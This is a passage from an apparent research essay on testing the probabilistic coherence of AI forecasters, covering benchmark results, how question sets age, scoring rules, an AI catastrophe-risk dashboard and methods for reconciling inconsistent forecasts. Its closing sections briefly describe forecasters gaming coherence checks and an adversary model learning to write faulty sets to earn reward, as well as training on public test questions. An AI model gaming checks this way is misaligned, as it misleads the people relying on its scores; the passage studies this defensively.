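Paleka and colleagues tested one forecaster, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that reasoned step by step, on the set. It exceeded the cut-off of 0.01 on 49% of the negation sets, 37% of the paraphrase sets, 46% of the ANDOR sets and 7% of the CONSEQUENCE sets. These results are now two years old. With 300 sets per check, chance could move a rate near 50% by about 6 percentage points either way.

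The only later public results appear to be from Chandak and colleagues, who ran two small models on the set in 2025. They tested Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster-8B, which is Qwen3-8B further trained on forecasting questions. The table compares the two models' average arbitrage scores (lower is better) on seven of the checks.

| Check | GPT-4o, share failed | GPT-4o, average score | Qwen3-8B, average score | OpenForecaster-8B, average score |
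|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 49% | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| AND | 23% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| OR | 36% | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| BUT | 58% | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| COND | 66% | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| CONDCOND | 65% | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 35% | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| All ten checks | – | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Training reduced the overall score by 15% but made the negation score 46% worse. One possible reason is the training data, which contained about 52,000 open-ended questions and only 2,000 Yes/No questions. On an open-ended question, the model names an answer and gives the probability that it is right, so the model gets little practice at judging whether an event will fail to happen.

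Untrained Qwen3-8B scored about the same overall as GPT-4o, a much more expensive model. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different prompts and ran their tests about a year apart. There seem to be no published results for the leading models of 2026.

### How question sets age

A question that depends on a named source becomes less reliable as its deadline moves further away. If a source has a 3% chance each year of closing or changing what it publishes, the chance that it has done so is below 1% after three months but 26% after ten years. At that rate, if a question and its negation both default to No when the source is missing, and clear Yes and No answers are equally likely, a coherent forecaster's inconsistency score passes 0.01 at about three and a half years and reaches 0.071 at ten. Defaulting both questions to No is therefore harmless in a quarterly tournament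 but can spoil a long-range set.

Research tools can also stop working. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues wanted to test another team's well-known forecasting system, but changes to Google's news service had already broken it. Question writers can reduce the risk of losing a source by naming a backup, or by accepting figures from whichever body takes over the publication, as long as they apply the same rule to every question in the set.

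Definitions also change. Another of their published questions is whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of artificial intelligence in energy management before 2028, and people may use the term "artificial intelligence" differently by then. This does little harm if all the questions in a set share one written definition, because the forecaster faces the same uncertainty in each. It does more harm if someone rewrites one question a few years later using the newer meaning.

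Some seeds resolve early, because a question about whether something will happen before 2028 resolves Yes as soon as it happens. By early December 2026, about two thirds of the period from October 2024 to January 2028 had passed. If 20% of the seeds eventually resolve Yes and the events are spread evenly over the period, about 13% of the seeds would already have resolved Yes, and about a quarter of the sets built from two seeds would contain at least one of them.

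A forecaster with a search engine can look up a settled event and pass the negation check by answering 99% to the question and 1% to its negation. If GPT-4o's negation failure rate of 49% fell to zero on 13% of the pairs, its overall rate would drop to about 42% with no improvement in its forecasting. The 2024 baseline is therefore not directly comparable with a result from a forecaster that searches the web today.

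### A conditional question after the election

Paleka and colleagues' example about the space industry includes questions about the 2026 House election, the industry's revenues, and those revenues under each election result. The election question is no longer open, because the Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 seats (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026).

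The House question is therefore settled as Yes. The revenue question that assumes a Democratic majority now means the same as the plain revenue question, so a forecaster that knows the result should give both the same probability. The other conditional question, which assumes that the Democrats failed to win a majority, is void. Its probability is undefined for someone who is certain of the result, because calculating it means dividing the probability that the Democrats failed and revenues reach the target by the probability that the Democrats failed, and both are now zero.

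The EXPEVIDENCE check still runs, but it multiplies the answer to the void question by the probability that the Democrats didn't win, which is now zero. The forecaster can answer 5% or 95% to that question without changing the result. The set now checks only whether the forecaster gives the same answer to two paraphrases of one question, which makes the other two questions unnecessary.

Even after the election, the question set can test the coherence of a model that has no search tool and whose training ended before it. Such a model can still give the Democrats a 70% chance, and its forecasts must still agree with one another.

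A forecaster that searches for some questions but not others causes more trouble. Suppose an outcome has a 50% chance if the Democrats win the House. For the House question, the forecaster looks up the election and answers 99%. For the question about both events, it doesn't search, uses its old estimate of 70% for the election, and answers 35%. The COND set then scores 0.022 and fails. The forecasts are incoherent, but because the forecaster searched inconsistently, not because it misunderstood conditional questions.

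### Keeping a set up to date

Researchers can regenerate the 2028 set for 2030 or 2035 by changing the two dates in the prompt. Paleka and colleagues describe the set as a prototype for a benchmark that would continue with new dates.

Between new editions, an agent with web access could check every seed before each test and retire any set that contains a settled one. Events that happen early would then leave the collection, and those that remain become less likely as the deadline approaches. The event in the earlier example falls from a 34% chance with four years left to 10% with one year left. Without new sets, the collection therefore drifts towards unlikely events, which are harder to score. Adding sets with later deadlines keeps the mix more stable.

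To compare results from different editions, researchers could run the same reference forecaster on both. An open model such as Qwen3-8B is suitable because anyone can keep a copy of its weights, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it alone controls. If the reference model's violation rate rises from 40% to 50% between editions, the new questions are probably harder.

The 2028 questions and GPT-4o's forecasts for them are public. Paleka and colleagues note that accidental training on the set doesn't automatically invalidate the results, because there are no answers to memorize. A model that memorized GPT-4o's forecasts would reproduce its violations. Deliberate training is a bigger risk, since a developer could teach a model mutually consistent probabilities for these questions. Paleka and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks keep some questions secret.

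A much lower violation rate on the public part than on the secret part would suggest that the model was trained on the public questions. With 300 question sets in each part and violation rates near 50%, a difference of up to about 8 percentage points could be due to chance. Testing a company's model also exposes the secret questions to that company, so researchers would have to replace them regularly.

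### Very unlikely events

Many important long-range questions concern very unlikely events, where the choice of score matters a great deal. The arbitrage score is logarithmic, while Yuan and colleagues measure negation and partition errors by squaring the gap. The table applies both measures to pairs of forecasts for two questions with the same meaning.

| Forecasts | Arbitrage score | Squared gap |
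|---|---|---|
| 50% and 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1% and 2% | 0.0017 | 0.0001 |
| 0% and 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% and 0.9% | 0.0072 | 0.0001 |

The squared gap between 1% and 2% is the same as between 50% and 51%, although the first pair differs by a factor of two. On a set of rare events, almost any forecaster would get an excellent squared score. The arbitrage score distinguishes the two pairs, but it is sensitive to rounding near zero. A forecaster that gives only whole percentages fails when it moves from 0% to 1% but passes easily when it moves from 1% to 2%.

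The last pair also passes, although one forecast is ninety times the other. For two small probabilities a and b, the arbitrage score is approximately (√a − √b)², so the pair fails only if the square roots differ by at least 0.1. Forecasts for two paraphrases of a question therefore always pass if both are below about 1%, whatever their ratio.

Paleka and colleagues also calculate a "frequentist" score, based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. These shares vary by chance, and the score measures how far the real forecasts are from coherence in units of that variation. Since the variation is smaller near 0% and 100%, this score is also stricter there than a squared gap. The choice of score affects the baseline too, since GPT-4o failed 89% of the CONDCOND sets by the frequentist score instead of 65%, and 81% of the BUT sets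 instead of 58%.

For very unlikely events, a tolerance based on ratios would make more sense. A researcher could ask each question several times to see how much the answers vary, then flag paraphrases whose typical answers differ by more than that, for example by a factor of three. Paleka and colleagues suggest, but don't test, another check that would suit rare events. They would ask for the probabilities of two events, ask separately which is more likely, and see whether the answers agree. A forecaster that gives 0.01% and 0.9% would contradict itself if it called the first event more likely.

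### A dashboard of long-range risks

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* announced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of language models' forecasts of catastrophes over periods from six months to the end of the century. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro made the first forecasts, and the dashboard reports the median.

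Many of these questions are logically related. A catastrophe by 2030 also counts as a catastrophe by 2050, and one caused by AI also counts as one from any cause. The table shows the published medians, and the last column gives the arbitrage score if the models had swapped the two probabilities in each row.

| Period | Caused by AI | Any cause | Score if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.0001 |
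| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.0013 |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.0023 |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.0086 |

The medians are in the right order down the columns and across the rows. But the last column shows that if the models had given an AI catastrophe a higher probability than a catastrophe of any kind in every period, all four pairs would still have scored below the usual cut-off of 0.01 and passed.

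The test would be stricter if the models also forecast the probability that a catastrophe occurs by 2050 but AI causes none. A single coherent forecaster that gave the probabilities in the table would have to answer 8.5% − 6% = 2.5%. This is the BUT check, which requires the probabilities to add up exactly instead of only being in the right order.

Such checks should use each model's own forecasts, because medians across models can hide violations or create them. If every model gives the broader event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, the medians will be in the right order too. But the medians can also be in the right order when one model has the two probabilities backwards. With sums, the medians can be incoherent even when every model is coherent. Suppose four models forecast a partition of four outcomes, and each gives 70% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the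 other three. Each model's forecasts add up to 100%, but the median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 40%.

The institute also asks conditional questions. Each model forecasts how the best AI system will score in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. It then forecasts the risks twice, first assuming the score will be above the model's median forecast and then assuming it will be below. Each case has a probability of one half, so the unconditional forecast should be the average of the two conditional ones, and neither conditional forecast can be more than double the unconditional one.

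The questions will also need upkeep. For now, "within 12 months" ends before the end of 2030, so a catastrophe in the shorter period implies one in the longer. After the end of 2029, the 12-month period will extend beyond 2030 and the implication will reverse. Some smaller incidents count if they cause 100,000 deaths or an equivalent amount of harm, such as $220 billion in damages. A dollar threshold like this needs a fixed price year because, with inflation of 2% a year, $220 billion in 2100 would buy only what about $51 billion buys in 2026.

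According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models make new forecasts every week. Each searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute's description of this process doesn't mention a coherence check. Adding one would mostly mean comparing forecasts the dashboard already collects, as long as they come from the same week. But a model that forecasts several periods in one answer can easily put its probabilities in order, so separate queries would be needed to test whether it is coherent without that help.

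The institute's main argument for trusting the forecasts is that an AI model matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on ForecastBench in July 2026. That result covers questions with known outcomes and may not carry over to forecasts of AI risk decades ahead. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

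Human forecasts for the same events are lower than the models'. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* included AI experts and superforecasters. The experts gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI by 2050 and a 4.2% chance of one from any cause, compared with the models' 6% and 8.5%. Both pairs are in the right order, so a coherence check can't show which is closer to the truth.

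## What does a violation on a generated set show about the forecaster?

A violation can have three causes. The question set may be faulty, for example because a question and its supposed negation can both resolve No. The forecaster's answers may vary at random from one run to the next. Or the forecaster may be incoherent, with answers that would still conflict when averaged over many runs. One forecast per question can't distinguish these causes, but repeated forecasts can isolate the random variation.

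### Random variation between runs

Suppose a forecaster gives an event and its negation 50% each on average, but each answer varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It will fail nearly half of its negation checks at the usual cut-off of 0.01. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it will fail about 16%. Averaging ten runs of each question before scoring would reduce the first failure rate to under 3%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) makes the general point that averages over a limited number of samples are usually incoherent, even when the forecaster's long-run averages are coherent.

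The frequentist score of Paleka and colleagues allows for some variation by assuming a standard deviation of 2.5 points for an event at 50%. They chose that figure to make the score about as strict as the arbitrage score, and left measuring each forecaster's own variation to future work.

Yuan and colleagues ran their GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times on every question and averaged the answers. Negation error fell by 76%, chain violations by 53%, and partition error by only 21%. For negations and partitions, we can use these figures to estimate how much of the error was random. Let b be the long-run average gap between a set's total and 1, and let v be the variance of that gap between runs. The average squared gap is then

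one run: b² + v

average of ten runs: b² + v/10.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.9v, so v is the drop in error divided by 0.9.

| Relation | Error, one run | Error, average of ten | Random part (v) | Stable part (b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.0468 | 0.0112 | 0.0396 (85%) | 0.0072 (15%) |
| Partition | 0.2237 | 0.1763 | 0.0526 (24%) | 0.1711 (76%) |

Most of the negation error was therefore random, while most of the partition error was stable across runs. The stable parts correspond to typical gaps of about 8 points for negations and 41 points for partitions. A forecaster that gives each of five outcomes 8 points too much in every run would produce a partition gap of about 40 points, and averaging across runs would not remove it.

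Chains need a different argument because their score adds up drops instead of squaring gaps. If the average forecasts over many runs were in the right order in every chain, and the variation between runs followed a normal distribution, averaging ten runs would cut violations by at least 68%. The actual reduction was 53%, which suggests that some chains would be in the wrong order even after averaging many runs. This isn't proof, because occasional extreme answers would also make averaging less effective.

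Negated questions also seem harder for GPT-5.1 than the originals. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) was 0.152 on the seed questions and 0.176 on their negations. A coherent forecaster would get the same score on both, since each pair asks about the same event. The same arithmetic as above implies that GPT-5.1's answers varied by roughly 10 points between runs on the seeds and 17 on the negations, which may explain much of the difference in scores.

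Whether random variation should count as incoherence depends on the purpose of the test. It should count for someone who asks each question only once, because they have to act on the answers they get. *Dutch Books for Language Models* scores each of five runs separately and then averages the scores, so the result still reflects that variation. A researcher who wants to know whether a model systematically overrates some outcomes should average the forecasts before scoring them.

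### Is the stable part the forecaster's fault?

Repetition can't remove a gap caused by a faulty set, so the stable part of the error is only an upper limit on stable incoherence. Hand-checks by Yuan and colleagues imply, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.82% of the accepted sets of each kind were faulty.

Most of the stable partition error of 0.1711 is real incoherence. For faulty partitions alone to produce it, the probabilities in that 5.82% of partitions would need to have totals about 170 points away from 100%. The gap would be smaller if the faults were concentrated in one kind of seed, but it would still be implausibly large.

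The case is less clear for negations. If the faulty pairs were spread evenly, their gaps would typically have to be 35 points to explain the stable error, but about 20 points would be enough if they all came from prediction-market questions. A fault in a market pair counts for more because the scores give market and dataset questions equal weight, although there are far fewer market questions.

In single runs, the negation error was 0.077 on market questions but only 0.016 on dataset questions. More faulty negations among the market questions can explain only a small part of this difference if each faulty pair has a constant gap across runs. In the ten-run results, the random part of the error averaged 0.0396 across the two kinds of question. Even if all of the dataset error were random, the random part of the market error would have to be at least 0.063, or 81% of the total, to produce that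 average.

The market questions may vary more because answering them depends on news searches, which can return different articles each time. Ambiguous wording may also contribute, since the model may interpret an unclear term differently from run to run. Some of the "random" error may therefore come from bad questions.

For partitions the pattern is reversed, with errors of 0.120 on market questions and 0.328 on dataset questions. By the same reasoning, at least two thirds of the dataset figure is stable. A forecaster can thus be worse on market questions for negations and worse on dataset questions for partitions, so a single violation rate doesn't describe its coherence in general.

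### A procedure for separating the causes

A researcher can start by asking every question several times, each time in a new session. Suppose that ten answers to a question average 42% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and ten answers to its negation average 70% with a standard deviation of 12 points. The averages add up to 112%, which is 12 points above 100%. The standard error of the total is √(10² + 12²)/√10 ≈ 4.9 points, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it for this pair.

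In a large test, however, chance will produce many gaps of this size. If all 1,580 of Yuan and colleagues' negation pairs were sound and the forecaster were coherent on average, a 5% significance test would still flag about 79 of them. The worst pairs in any batch will also look worse than they are, because chance is part of the reason they ranked worst. Running the flagged pairs again and using only the new answers solves both problems.

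The next step is to give the same sets to several forecasters. If only one of them fails a set, the set is probably sound. If they all fail in the same direction, the set may be flawed, or the forecasters may share a weakness. In an example from Filbry and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, made the same mistake, with probabilities of 70% and 80%. The set is sound because the two questions differ only in the threshold.

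Researchers can also compare forecasters by testing them on the same sets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* tested 15 models on one fixed group of questions about stock returns. A trader could make about 100 times as much guaranteed profit from the forecasts of the least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, as from those of the most coherent, GPT-OSS-120B. Differences in coherence were statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while differences in accuracy were significant for only 32. The coherence and accuracy rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

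Such comparisons need identical prompts. In the same study, adding a relevant news headline made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase its incoherence tenfold. A difference between two published violation rates may therefore come from the prompts instead of the models.

The last step is to reread the sets with the largest stable gaps. The readers shouldn't see the forecasts, because someone who knows that two probabilities add to 130% will look harder for a loophole. Some sets that passed should be mixed in without labels. If readers find faults in 20% of the failed sets and 2% of the passing sets, faults explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

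One of Filbry and colleagues' paraphrase pairs shows why rereading the questions matters. The first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so the first event is broader. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, gave the first a probability of 70% and the second 60%. Filbry and colleagues count this as a violation, but it may be a sensible answer.

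### Asking separately and asking together

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models become more coherent when they can see their earlier answers. They used ten negation pairs, ten paraphrase pairs and ten chains of six thresholds, mostly adapted from ForecastBench. When each question had its own chat, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and relation. When all the questions in a set shared one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 10% of the sets and Gemma 4 31B failed 1 of 30.

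The study concludes that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a lasting picture of the world shared across separate chats. The first claim is well supported. The second is harder to establish because the study counts any deviation as a violation, however small, and doesn't separate random variation from stable incoherence. A chain of six forecasts can easily fall out of order by chance. The sample is also small, so one failure in 30 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%.

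A model that answers related questions in one chat may make its forecasts coherent just by doing arithmetic on its earlier answers, and coherence doesn't guarantee better forecasts. For example, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a cluster of questions, its initial forecasts, and the rules those forecasts had to satisfy, then asked it to reconsider the forecasts together. The new forecasts satisfied every rule, but their Brier score was 4% worse.

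Systems that divide work among several models may not share a chat. Kotawala describes one in which four specialist models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest American AI startup IPO of 2026. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to occur, so the probabilities should have added to 100%, but they added to 250%. Each model had answered only one question, so none had contradicted itself.

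### The seeds change what a violation predicts

If violations reflect a lack of skill, forecasters with more violations should have worse Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues tested this on models from 2024, using seeds scraped from forecasting platforms and generated from news articles. The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage score and the Brier score for some of their checks. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

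| Check | Scraped questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Model setups with more negation violations tended to forecast less accurately on the scraped questions but slightly more accurately on the news questions. Both correlations are imprecise because Paleka and colleagues had at most 15 setups and excluded any that did worse than random guessing. If 14 remained and we treat them as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.1 to 0.86 on the scraped questions and −0.75 to 0.2 on the news questions. The setups weren't independent, because many used the same model with and without written reasoning, so the true uncertainty is larger.

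General ability also accounts for some of the agreement, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. A model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the scraped questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Negation violations correlated with Brier score at 0.60 on the scraped questions, so they were only a slightly better guide to forecasting skill than MMLU. COND was a much better guide. Only COND and CONDCOND had correlations above 0.7 on both kinds of seed question, and AND came next, with 0.68 and 0.54.

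The correlation also depends on the score. For EXPEVIDENCE on scraped questions, it was 0.20 with the arbitrage score and 0.77 with the frequentist score. Anyone who wants to use violations as a substitute for accuracy should first test the same checks, score and type of seed on resolved questions.

### Passing without skill

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks: NEGATION, PARAPHRASE, EXPEVIDENCE, CONSEQUENCE, AND, OR and ANDOR. It fails only BUT, COND and CONDCOND, where the two sides of the equation differ. In BUT, for example, 50% would have to equal 50% + 50%. The forecaster would also fail any partition with more than two outcomes.

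A forecaster can pass every coherence check and still be badly wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* gives the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It assigns 100% to every event consistent with that future and 0% to every other event. No trader can exploit a contradiction between its forecasts, but anyone who bets on what actually happens will make a lot of money. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that, in general, if no combination of bets guarantees a profit against a set of forecasts, then some probability distribution agrees with all of them, but that distribution may describe the world very poorly.

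Paleka and colleagues tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more coherent. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related ones, and asks an ordinary forecaster about all of them. It then treats the forecasts as market prices, calculates the coherent probabilities that an ideal trader would move them to, and returns the adjusted probability for the original question. It can repeat the process by applying the same correction to the forecasts for the related questions.

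The method doesn't guarantee coherence even on the relation it uses. Suppose the original forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The method corrects the first forecast to about 55%, halfway between 50% and 60%, and the second to about 65%, halfway between 60% and 70%. The two corrected forecasts still differ by 10 points.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions, after four rounds of correction with one type of check.

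| Measure | No correction | NEGATION | PARAPHRASE | EXPEVIDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION score | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| PARAPHRASE score | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| AND score | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| COND score | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting with negations almost eliminated negation violations, but it more than doubled the COND score and made the forecasts less accurate. Someone who looked only at the negation check would have thought the forecaster had improved greatly.

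A possible reason is that the model underestimates the probability that an unlikely conjunction won't happen. If it gives a conjunction 10% and its negation 60%, the correction raises the conjunction to about 21%, which may be more than its forecasts for the two separate events allow. The increase in the AND score fits this explanation, but Paleka and colleagues didn't test it.

Correcting with EXPEVIDENCE went better, improving the average score on all ten checks and lowering the Brier score by about 6%. Paleka and colleagues still found no clear evidence that the method reliably improves accuracy, and these were preliminary runs on one small model. The corrected forecast also used 13 separate forecasts instead of one, so some of the improvement may have come from averaging out noise. A fair comparison would give the uncorrected model 13 runs as well.

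### Training a model on generated clusters

Yuan and colleagues had more success with what they call reconciliation, in which a second model revises the first one's forecasts. The reconciler is a version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that they trained on generated clusters. It receives every question in a cluster, along with GPT-5.1's forecasts and its reasons for them, and gives a new probability for each question.

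Training rewarded the model about equally for accuracy on the seed questions, coherence across the cluster, and staying close to the original forecasts. On test questions released after its training data ended, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the three kinds of violation fell by 82–90%.

Yuan and colleagues removed one component at a time and tried several simpler methods to find out what caused the improvement. The table gives the changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, with negations and partitions combined.

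| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition violations | Chain violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Reconciler, no reward for coherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Reconciler, without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Reconciler, ten runs of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
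| Smallest change that makes the forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |

Without GPT-5.1's reasons, the reconciler removed nearly as many violations but lost most of its gain in accuracy. The reasons can show which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence, which can't be seen from the numbers alone. In Yuan and colleagues' election example, the smallest change that makes the forecasts of 40% and 50% consistent sets both to 45%, which makes the first forecast worse if 40% was right.

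The other rows give less support to the idea that coherence itself made the forecasts more accurate. The reconciler was just as accurate with no reward for coherence, and almost as accurate when it saw ten runs of one question instead of a cluster of related questions. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the reconciler's lead in accuracy over a plain average of ten runs. The related questions and the reward clearly improved coherence, but they may have had almost no effect on the accuracy of the seed forecasts.

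They may have helped more with the derived questions. The Brier score on negations fell by 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141, almost closing the gap with the original questions. Someone who asks the negated version of a question would therefore see a larger improvement than the headline figure.

The reconciler was trained and tested on the same three relations, in clusters made by the same generator. Yuan and colleagues didn't test it on conjunctions or conditional questions. Given the ArbitrageForecaster results, a test on relations outside the training data would be the most informative next step.

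Training on faulty sets can also make a forecaster less accurate. Suppose two questions written as opposites can both resolve No, and a forecaster correctly gives each a 45% chance of Yes. Forcing the total to 100% changes both forecasts to 50% and makes both worse. Kotawala proves that correcting forecasts to fit a relation improves the expected Brier score if the relation holds, but can worsen it otherwise. In his experiments, the correction clearly improved accuracy for negations, conjunctions and partitions, but the gain for disjunctions was small and uncertain. He attributes the weaker result to some disjunctions whose recorded answers didn't match those of their parts.

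### Letting another model look for failures

When developers train a forecaster on a coherence score, it may learn to satisfy the checks without understanding events any better. To prevent this, Paleka and colleagues suggest using an adversarial model to write checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. Andrews similarly proposes using a second model to design new tests based on the results of earlier ones, but neither reports an experiment with this approach.

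An adversary would quickly expose a forecaster that always answers 50%, because it would switch from negations to partitions with many outcomes. It could also combine relations that never appeared together in a forecaster's training. A fixed list of checks can't adapt, and a developer can tune a forecaster to pass them.

A faulty set is one of the easiest ways to produce a violation, so an adversary rewarded for violations will learn to write faulty sets. Even without such learning, faulty sets are more common among the failures than among all candidate sets. Suppose 1% of candidate sets are faulty, and the forecaster fails all of those and 5% of the sound ones. Faulty sets then make up about 17% of the failures. Their share could be much higher if the adversary keeps only the largest violations, because a mismatch in a definition or source can produce a very large score.

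The adversary should therefore get no reward for a set until a separate judge has accepted it. Even then, the adversary may learn to write faults that the judge misses. It would be safer if the adversary chose only the events and the type of relation, and a program assembled the questions from fixed text. The pipeline should also rerun each set that the forecaster fails in new sessions before giving a reward. Otherwise the adversary will learn to find questions with noisy answers instead of stable contradictions.

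The resulting failure rate would describe only the hardest sets the adversary could find, so researchers would still need a random sample to estimate how often the forecaster fails on ordinary ones. They would also need questions with known answers to catch a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by 150%, because coherence checks alone would miss that error.
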